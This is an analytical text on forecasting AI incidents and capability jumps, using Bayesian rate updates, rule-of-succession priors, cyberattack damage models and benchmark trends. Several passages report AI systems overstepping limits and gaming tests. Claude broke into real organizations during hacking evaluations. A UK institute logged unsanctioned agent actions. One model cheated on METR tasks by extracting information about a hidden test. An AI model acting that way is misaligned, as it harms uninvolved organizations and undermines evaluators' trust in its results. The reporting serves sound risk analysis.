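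Companies' disclosures can arrive in batches too. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had been testing its Claude models on hacking exercises that it believed had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left a connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six involved the same organization, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

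The earliest of these three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, had identified all three by the next day, and published its account on July 30. The two affected organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. A count of publicly known breaches would have included none of the three at the end of June and all of them at the end of July, even if the underlying rate had not changed.

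*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), traces the series of disclosures. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI's part in it became public on July 21, and Anthropic's report followed nine days later. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute described 17 unsanctioned actions by AI agents during its own tests. IST asks who else was affected. Nobody can answer that by counting disclosures, because organizations that never checked their records have nothing to disclose.

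Unlike incident databases, Anthropic's review has a denominator. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to other settings because all six runs depended on the open connection, and four of them used an exercise whose fictional company happened to share its name with a real website.

Forecasters should say whether they are predicting how many AI incidents will happen in a period or how many will become public in it. The two numbers can differ widely, and estimating them requires different data.

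### Updating a yearly rate

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that at least one serious AI security breach will become public in the next three months. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

She starts by assuming that breaches become public independently of each other at a steady rate of r per year. The number in T years then follows a Poisson distribution, under which the probability of exactly n breaches is

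(rT)ⁿ e^(−rT) / n!.

She doesn't know r, so she needs a prior over its possible values. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

r^(a−1) e^(−br).

The number a is called the shape, and b is measured in years of exposure. The mean is a/b, and the prior has roughly the same effect as having already observed a events in b years. Our forecaster picks a shape of 1 and an exposure of 0.5 years, which gives a prior mean of 2 breaches a year. She is very unsure of the true rate, and her prior gives a 14% chance that it is below 0.3 and about the same chance that it is above 4.

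She then looks at the record and finds six breaches in the past nine months, or 0.75 years. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the prior by the probability of this evidence at each value of r. Leaving out factors that do not involve r, she gets

r^(a−1) e^(−br) × rⁿ e^(−rT) = r^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+T)r).

This is another gamma distribution. All she has to do is add the number of events to the shape and the years of observation to the exposure:

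| | Shape | Exposure in years | Mean rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Evidence | 6 | 0.75 | 8 |
| Posterior | 7 | 1.25 | 5.6 |

For a known rate, the chance of no breach in the next t years is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the posterior gives

[b / (b + t)]^a,

where a and b are now the posterior values. Three months is 0.25 years, so the chance of no breach is (1.25/1.5)⁷, or 28%. The chance of at least one is 72%. If she had treated the rate of 5.6 as certain, she would have said 75%. Her uncertainty about the rate makes little difference here.

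Her answer depends much more on her inputs. With a prior exposure of 2 years instead of 0.5, her prior mean would have been half a breach a year, and her forecast for the next three months would have been 46%. If a single review had uncovered three of the six breaches and she had counted them as one disclosure, her original prior would have given a forecast of 60%.

Underreporting also matters. If only half of all breaches ever become public, and those do so immediately, the chance that a breach becomes public is still 72%, but the chance that one happens is about 90%.

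### Growth and clustering

A steady rate is hard to defend when the use of AI is growing quickly. Suppose instead that the rate doubles every year. Nine months ago it was about 59% of what it is today, so the past nine months count as 0.585 years of exposure at today's rate. The next three months count as 0.273 years rather than 0.25 because the rate will keep rising. If the forecaster applies her original prior to today's rate, the exposure in her posterior is 1.085 years and the chance of at least one breach rises to 79%.

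To do this, she needs to know the growth rate. She could estimate it from the same record, but six events are too few, and a rise in reporting would look just like a rise in breaches. The 55% increase in the AI Incident Database between 2024 and 2025 could likewise reflect more incidents, more reporting, or both.

Clustering is another departure from the simple model. Under a Poisson distribution the variance of a count equals its mean. Real counts often vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. One cause is uncertainty about the rate itself. If the forecaster averages the Poisson distribution over her posterior for r, the result is a negative binomial distribution, with mean at/b and variance

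(at/b) × (1 + t/b).

For the next full year, her expected number of breaches is 5.6 and the variance is 10.1. The extra spread makes both a quiet year and a very bad one more likely:

| Breaches in the next year | Poisson with a rate of 5.6 | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Ten or more | 5.9% | 11.5% |

Disclosing breaches in batches also causes overdispersion, and it can greatly change short-term forecasts. Suppose an average of 5.6 breaches become public each year, but half of the batches contain one breach and half contain three. That makes an average of 2.8 batches a year, so the chance of at least one disclosure in the next three months is 50%. If the same number of breaches came out one at a time, the chance would be 75%. A forecaster who ignores batches will therefore overestimate the chance of a disclosure soon and underestimate the chance of three breaches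 coming out together.

### A forecast of recorded incidents to 2030

A team at a forecasting hackathon in 2025 fitted a more elaborate model to the AI Incident Database. The model was mainly a Poisson regression, in which the expected number of incidents grows by a constant factor each year. The team allowed the trend to change in 2021, when the numbers began to climb, and gave more weight to recent years. A separate regression split each year's total among seven kinds of risk. To estimate the uncertainty, the team simulated many possible futures with a negative binomial growth process and took the range that contained 90% of the results.

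The team tested the model by forecasting each year's total from 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. The forecasts were 91, 120 and 204, and the recorded totals were 98, 149 and 215. The average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple baseline that took the average of the previous three years and scaled it up by recent growth. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, but its average error was higher because its 2024 forecast was 55 incidents too low.

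The team reported that its 90% intervals contained the true total in all three years. This is weak evidence that the intervals are well calibrated, because intervals with only a 50% chance of containing each total would still contain all three one time in eight. The team also used these same three years to set the width of the intervals. It chose a wider setting after a narrower one missed 2023, which left no year to test the wider setting on.

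The main forecast was that recorded incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030, from 215 to between about 1,250 and 2,500. The median was 1,902, with the largest totals in malicious use, misinformation and failures of AI systems themselves. The starting point of 215 is doubtful because it is the recorded total for 2024, and the model's median for 2025 was 302. Measured from 302, the rise is roughly 4- to 8-fold in five years.

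The range for 2030 also looks too narrow. Its width is about two-thirds of the median, while the intervals in the one-year-ahead backtests had an average relative width of about 1.7. Uncertainty about a growing quantity should normally increase the further ahead the forecast looks.

Stanford HAI counted 362 incidents in 2025, 20% more than the model's median forecast of 302. The comparison is not exact, because the hackathon team's data had 215 incidents for 2024 and Stanford HAI's had 233, but the model's forecasts were also too low in each of the three test years. The median forecast for 2026 was 438. The AI Incident Database added 257 entries between February and July 2026, a pace of more than 500 a year, though many of them are for incidents from earlier years.

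The model describes recorded incidents, so it does not show that harm will rise sixfold. The team reported that a single person had compiled half of the reports. If that person took a year off, the count could fall even if actual incidents did not. The method also rules out declines in the forecast totals, so part of the predicted rise is assumed. The team acknowledged that growth would level off once AI is in use nearly everywhere and that new laws could change the numbers, but the model accounts for neither.

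### Events with no past case

Some of the incidents that worry people most have never happened. Their observed frequency is zero, but a forecaster who used that as the probability would be claiming that such an incident is impossible. In the 18th century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this problem while asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow.

Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance p of happening each year, and that before looking at any evidence we consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. For a given p, the chance of N empty years in a row is (1 − p)^N. Averaged over all values of p, this is

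1 / (N + 1).

By the same reasoning, the chance of N + 1 empty years in a row is 1/(N + 2). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that next year will be empty, given that the first N were:

(N + 1) / (N + 2).

The chance that the event happens next year is the remaining 1/(N + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession for an event that has not yet happened. If the event has happened in s of the N years, the same method gives (s + 1)/(N + 2), as if we had seen one extra year with the event and one without it. This rule is a special case of Carnap's formula, with two kinds of year and a λ of 2.

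After ten years without the event, the rule gives a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, for the next year. After four, it gives 1/6, or about 17%. A forecaster in late 2026 could defend either number for the same event. She has about four years to count if she thinks today's risks began when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and ten if she thinks AI from 2016 was similar enough to include. The choice of start date alone changes her forecast by a factor of two.

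Starting the count in an earlier year lowers the estimate still more. But a past year is informative only if the event could have happened then for much the same reasons as it could happen next year. The absence of AI disasters in 1850 is not reassuring, because there were no AI systems to cause one.

Ten years without the event do not rule out a high risk either. If the true chance were 26% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of it not happening in ten years.

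### Counting use instead of years

Years may be the wrong thing to count. If each use of an AI system carries a small risk, a year with twice as many uses offers twice as many chances for something to go wrong. The gamma-Poisson method can handle this by measuring exposure in uses. With a shape of 1, a prior exposure close to zero and no events so far, the chance of at least one event in the next period is

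next exposure / (past exposure + next exposure).

When exposure is the same every year, ten years without an event give a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of one in the next year, which is close to Laplace's answer. If use instead doubles every year, starting from one unit, exposure over the ten years totals 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 units, and the next year adds 1,024. The chance of the event in that year is about 50%, because it has about as much exposure as all the previous years combined.

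The start date now hardly matters, because the early years contain so little use. If we count only four years of history, the past holds 15 units of use and the next year 16, and the chance is 52%.

This is a useful warning against treating a clean record as reassuring when use is growing fast, but the 50% depends heavily on the assumptions. If better safeguards halve the risk per use every year, they cancel out the doubling and the probability returns to 9%. If new systems can cause kinds of harm that old ones could not, past use is weaker evidence of safety and the probability is above 50%. Changing the prior's shape from 1 to 1/2, which puts more weight on rates near zero, gives 29%.

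Laplace's rule and the exposure version share a deeper problem. Before any evidence is seen, Laplace's rule gives every event a 50% chance of happening in its first year, however extraordinary it is.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson tried to fix this problem with Laplace's rule when he estimated how soon AI researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains his method. If participants in the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which many people regard as the start of AI research, had used Laplace's rule, they would have given AGI a 91% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within one, even though few ambitious technologies arrive in the first year of work on them.

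Davidson called his priors semi-informative because they use a little general knowledge about research but almost nothing about how AI works. They have four inputs. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success at the first attempt. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. The start date and the definition of a trial together determine how many failures, N, there have been. The chance of success at the next trial is

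v / (v/f + N).

When f is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the chance to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1.

Davidson mostly used one virtual success and a start date of 1956. For the first-trial probability, he looked at how long people took to reach comparable goals, including ambitious technologies that a serious field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. Epoch AI gives his best guess for this probability as 4%, which seems to be a mistake. With 65 failed years, it would imply a 14% chance of AGI by 2036, but his central estimate when counting calendar years was 4%. A first-trial probability of about 1 in 300 reproduces that estimate. Laplace's rule would have given a 19% chance of AGI by 2036.

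He also tried other kinds of trial. A trial could be a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers had spent on AI, or a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

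These are chances of AGI by 2036. Davidson gave each definition a weight of one third and arrived at an overall figure of 8%.

Under his definition by computing power, each doubling of computing power contains about 70 trials, whatever the starting amount, so the number of trials per year stays the same if computing power doubles every year. In the doubling example above, by contrast, the number of chances doubled when use doubled. Someone estimating the risk of an AI incident would have to decide which model is better, and could not do so from a record with no incidents.

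Davidson's 8% is now a historical example and should not serve as a current forecast. His framework leaves out evidence of how close existing systems are to AGI, a weakness he pointed out himself. A year of very fast progress that stops short of AGI therefore counts as another failure, which lowers the estimated chance of AGI the following year. Similarly, a forecaster who counts only AI disasters will lower her estimate after a year with many near misses but no disasters, even though the near misses may be her best evidence.

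### Multiplying the steps in a chain

A different approach is to break an event into steps that people know more about. Engineers have done this since at least 1975, when the Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a nuclear accident from the failure rates of individual parts. If an accident needs three things to go wrong, we can estimate its probability from the chance of each one given that the earlier ones have happened, even if no such accident has ever occurred.

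Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this idea to criminals and other attackers who use AI. They built models of nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each model estimates yearly economic damage from four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

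In an invented example, 50 groups each attempt 4 attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 30%, the expected damage nearly triples to $57 million, because the factors multiply.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and expert review. They broke the chance of success down further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics. To estimate how much AI changes the factors, they asked what an AI system could do for an attacker if it could solve tasks of a given difficulty on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. The models can therefore produce new estimates when AI systems score higher on these tests.

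Nine cybersecurity experts supplied these estimates for one of the nine kinds of attack. They did this through a Delphi study, in which they gave their numbers and ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other eight kinds, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the models' answers for implausible values.

The team linked the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which and assigns each a probability distribution. A computer then drew thousands of combinations of values from each expert's distributions and pooled the results. This keeps the disagreement between experts visible, whereas averaging their estimates first would have hidden much of it.

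For seven of the nine kinds of attack, the estimated damage was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. It was significantly higher again for a future system that could reliably solve every task in the two tests. No single factor explained the increase, and neither beginners nor skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that other experts could say precisely where they disagree.

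The link between test scores and real attacks is probably the weakest part of the models. Nobody has measured how many more people attempt ransomware when an AI system solves harder puzzles, so the experts had to guess. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew with the difficulty of the tasks. The models are therefore least informative about the future system.

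The language models are a questionable substitute for experts. On the one kind of attack where the team could compare the two, the models' probabilities were close to the experts', but their estimates of quantities were much lower. The models' estimates also had less uncertainty, especially for more capable AI. The comparison doesn't show which group was right, and the results for the other eight kinds of attack depend on the models.

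Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. If each of the four estimates is half the true value, the total is one-sixteenth of the true value. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but errors often have a common cause. An expert who underestimates AI in general may well underestimate its effect on every factor.

Multiplying the average pass rates for each step can also mislead when the steps depend on each other. Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers pass each one 30% of the time on average. Multiplying gives a 0.24% chance that the whole attack succeeds. But if half of the attackers are skilled and pass each step 55% of the time, while the rest pass only 5% of the time, the average for each step is still 30% and the overall chance is 2.5%, about ten times as high. The attackers who get through the early steps are mostly the skilled ones, who are more likely to pass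 the later steps too.

A Bayesian network can represent this if its builders include skill as a variable. But each added link requires more numbers, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They also argue that the older engineering methods work best when people can list the possible failures in advance, as they often can for a reactor. General-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings where no such list is complete.

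All nine models begin with the number of people who set out to attack someone. Better estimates of the four factors would not have helped anyone forecast the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, because nobody at either company set out to attack Hugging Face or the three organizations that Claude broke into.

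## Estimating the chance of a sudden jump in AI capability

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a sudden jump in AI capability by starting with how often other technologies have improved suddenly, then looking at AI's own record. In that record, she has to separate sudden changes in what AI systems can do from sudden changes in how people test them.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas, including the height of the tallest structure and the speed of a message across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend the advance arrived. It called a jump robust if the previous trend was regular enough that the new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of it.

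| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 (32%) |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused the 14 jumps in the last row. A thousand years of work on explosives had raised their power from about half that of the same weight of TNT to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and apparently never filled its holds. The other events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental ballistic missile.

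The 32% is too high for an ordinary trend because the researchers picked cases that were likely to show jumps. Discover reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. Separately, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumed that a third of these would hold up under closer study, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, but suspected that even 8% was too high.

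These are shares of trends over their whole recorded history, but a forecaster usually needs the chance for a single year. On average, a trend in the survey had a large robust jump in 0.1% of years, but 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps. If an AI measure gets six new records in a year, the first figure gives a 0.1% chance of a jump that year and the second gives 8%. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because many data points in the survey are decades apart, which leaves much more time for a dramatic change than the few months between two AI model releases.

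Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that Grace describes a point four years ahead of the trend as eye-catching.

Jumps were most common in trends that tracked a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for all the others. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a jump of a hundred years. If AI follows the same pattern, scores on narrow tests should jump more often than broad measures of ability.

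### A doubling in 18 days

One measure of AI capability seemed to jump in the spring of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by having them do the tasks. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success on this curve is 80%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster than people do.

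On April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's plot was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is 2.07 times as long, or 1.05 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives METR's doubling time as four months. At that rate, the increase would take 4.2 months.

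It therefore arrived at most about four months early, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. The 18 days are also weak evidence of how quickly the ability appeared, since METR warns that it may publish a result long after it starts measuring.

The ten-year threshold is almost useless for a measure that grows this fast. Ten years at four months per doubling is 30 doublings, so a model would have needed an 80% horizon of about 184,000 years to count as a jump. A model that arrived one year early would have had a horizon of 12 hours instead of 1.5, which would have been an enormous surprise but would not count. People who forecast jumps in AI should state the size they mean, preferably in months of progress.

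The May result still surprised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) that ran from April 20 to May 11. Panelists forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. Mythos reached that range with more than seven months of the year left.

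The panel's expectations explain much of the surprise. Its forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. That is close to the trend from 2019 through 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Extending the four-month doubling trend would have given 6.4 hours. Before METR published the Mythos result, traders on the prediction market Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* gave an 86% chance of a 3-hour horizon during 2026.

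Others expected a much bigger leap. When Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, a commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* converted the model's 93.9% score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, into an 80% horizon of 11 hours and called the result a "huge discontinuous jump". METR's later figure was less than a third of that. The commenter had already warned that near the top of a test, a few extra percentage points can translate into almost any horizon. On the same day, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used combined scores from many tests to predict a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, up from 12 for the previous leader. His forecast is hard to check because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

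### One puzzle test and a broad index

ARC-AGI-3 looks much more like a case of sudden progress. It is a set of small video games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported the following scores in 2026:

| Date | Model | Score | Log odds |
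|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at release | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| About June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

ARC Prize reported the June score in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and the September score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The September report describes Astra as "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but does not claim it is AGI.

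The biggest step was from 1.5% to 30.16% between June and July, but how many years of progress it represents depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The score had risen by one percentage point in roughly two months. At that constant rate, the next 28.7 points would have taken almost five years. But the score had also tripled in those two months, and if it had kept tripling every two months, it would have reached 30.16% in about five and a half months. Two earlier points are too few to show which curve is right, so this could not count as a robust jump.

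Broad measures rose much more steadily. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so a leap on one puzzle test need not move it much. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), cites Epoch AI's estimate that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, and an estimate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 for a version that OpenAI maintains internally. Both are roughly 15 points a year.

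By November, the index also showed signs of speeding up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the pre-Astra trend. METR had spent more than two months examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

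Whether AI progress looks like a jump depends on which models we count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi writes that there is a case for a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, if we count only public models. When he includes Anthropic's unreleased models, he sees a steady acceleration. If a company improves its models gradually but releases them rarely, public data can show sudden jumps.

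Performance on everyday work rose less sharply than ARC-AGI-3 scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its AI agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. That is a log-odds increase of 1.0 in seven months, compared with 5.8 for ARC-AGI-3 in about six. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate progress on real work, which is messier. The OpenAI figures, however, may understate progress, because staff may give the agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

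### New benchmarks and changed harnesses

New benchmarks tend to start with low scores because their designers choose tasks that current models fail. Scores then usually rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A one-unit rise in log odds takes a score from 1% to 2.7%, but from 38% to 62%. This pattern explains only part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, since the log odds rose by 3.3 between June and July, compared with 1.1 between March and June.

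Many benchmarks also pass through this steep stretch soon after they come out. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that models come close to the maximum score. If 40 independent benchmarks each have a 5% chance of a dramatic leap in a given year, the chance that at least one leaps is 87%. People will hear about the one that leaps, so a forecaster who chooses her evidence from the news repeats the selection problem of the historical survey.

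The harness, which is the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes its moves back, can make an even bigger difference. ARC Prize's official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long records instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. On the log-odds scale, this gain was slightly larger than the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra.

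ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing memory. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between the two Standard harness scores, 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a large rise.

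Even the Standard harness may have changed between tests. Around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, ARC Prize rewrote the default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. Nobody has published a rerun of the March models that would show how much this mattered. Testing the old and new models with the same harness, and preferably repeating the comparison with other harnesses, would help show whether the models themselves suddenly improved.

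Time horizons have similar problems. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as a submission that extracted information about a hidden test. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and found continued exponential growth in some abilities, while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment. Changing the set of tasks can break a trend, so a forecaster needs scores for several older models on the new set before treating the break as progress.

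### Thresholds and the dispute over emergent abilities

Gradual improvements can sometimes produce a real jump. Grace gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the record-holding ocean liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. But planes couldn't make the crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles, and they kept getting faster in the meantime. When they did cross, they were about four times as fast as ships.

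Someone who followed the speed and range of planes could have predicted roughly when the record for crossing the Atlantic would jump, while the record alone would have given little warning. The same was true of the ballistic missile, which has to travel at thousands of miles per hour to cross an ocean.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models, which were absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring method produced many of these jumps. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can show a sudden rise even when the underlying accuracy improves smoothly.

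Suppose that a task has 50 steps, that a model must get every one right, and that errors are independent. If the chance of getting one step right is a, the chance of completing the task is a⁵⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

Partial credit would show a modest improvement from 90% to 99%, but a test that gives credit only for complete answers would show something close to the rise on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 uses a different scoring method, so its rise may have a different cause. Small tests also hide early progress. When the true success rate is 0.5%, a model that tries 50 tasks once each has a 78% chance of completing none.

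Schaeffer and his colleagues had a good point about measurement, but a small improvement can still make a sudden practical difference, whichever score is used. An attacker whose AI system gets 49 of 50 steps right may have nothing useful, and one more correct step may give them a working attack. A forecaster who cares about the whole task can still use the smoother measure by forecasting the accuracy per step and the number of steps, then calculating when the task becomes feasible.

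Researchers have since shifted from debating whether emergence is real to trying to predict it. Some use smaller models to forecast what larger ones will be able to do, while others look for warning signs during a single model's training.

### Warning signs during training

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried the second approach on very small language models. He studied induction, the ability to complete a pair of symbols seen once before when the first symbol appears again. Earlier research had shown that before models develop this ability, they develop a component that reads the previous symbol. Howe tested whether the component's appearance predicts when induction will follow.

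He trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random starting point. Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The models developed the warning sign in almost the same order as they developed induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The sign appeared about 975 steps before induction, or roughly 15% of the training. A rule based on the model's overall prediction error ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected a change already under way.

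Howe used half of these models to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, which contained the right answer for all 15 of the others. He then fixed the rule in advance and tried it on two new setups, where it was right for 10 of 10 models in one and 9 of 10 in the other. But halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability. So he replaced the fixed gap with a rule that the warning comes about 84% of the way to the ability. This version was right in all five runs of a further test.

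The false-alarm test is the most useful part of the study. Howe trained 15 models that could not develop induction, because their training data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The warning sign never appeared in any of them. He also designed an artificial language in which looking back at the previous symbol was useful for a reason other than induction. The simple rule raised a false alarm on all ten models that learned this language but could not develop induction. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of induction in the model's behavior, raised no false alarms on these models.

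The correct rule gave no false alarms across all 33 blocked models. With so few cases, a rule with a real false-alarm rate of almost 9% would still have a 5% chance of producing this result. Suppose a company gives a dangerous ability a 5% chance of emerging during a training run, and the alarm always sounds when it does. An alarm would raise that probability to only about 37% if the false-alarm rate were 9%, compared with 84% if it were 1%.

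The numbers are unlikely to carry over to the largest AI systems. Howe studied one ability in models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card, and he registered his predictions in his own public repository instead of with an independent body. He says the main obstacles are that researchers don't know the warning signs for most abilities that worry people, and that a company usually trains a frontier model once, with no blocked version for comparison. In separate experiments, he found that an alarm tuned to avoid false alarms in ordinary training could stop giving useful warning when the training method changed.

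The testing method is easier to transfer. A company could train small models that deliberately lack an ability, check that its alarm does not go off, and report the warning time together with the false-alarm rate. Howe found the warning sign before the ability in three families of published models, which gives the basic idea a little support. Even a reliable alarm would warn of an ability only after training had begun, which is too late for a forecast of the following year.

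### A forecast with room for a jump

A yearly forecast can combine a smooth trend with a small chance of something unusual. Suppose that a forecaster wants to predict next year's gain on an index that normally rises by 15 points a year. In this invented example, she gives a 95% probability to smooth progress, for which the gain follows a normal distribution with mean 15 and standard deviation 3. She gives the remaining 5% to a jump component, a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 15. The probability density of a gain of x is then

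0.95 × N(x; 15, 3) + 0.05 × N(x; 15, 15),

where the two numbers after each x are the mean and the standard deviation.

The index then rises by 27 points. This is 12 more than the mean, which is 4 standard deviations for the smooth component but only 0.8 for the jump component. The likelihood ratio in favor of the jump component is

(3/15) × exp[12²/(2 × 3²) − 12²/(2 × 15²)] = 0.2 × exp(8 − 0.32) ≈ 433.

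Her prior odds were 1 to 19, so her posterior odds are 433 to 19 and the probability of the jump component is about 96%. Smaller gains have much less effect:

| Gain | Probability of the jump component |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1% |
| 21 | 7% |
| 24 | 44% |
| 27 | 96% |

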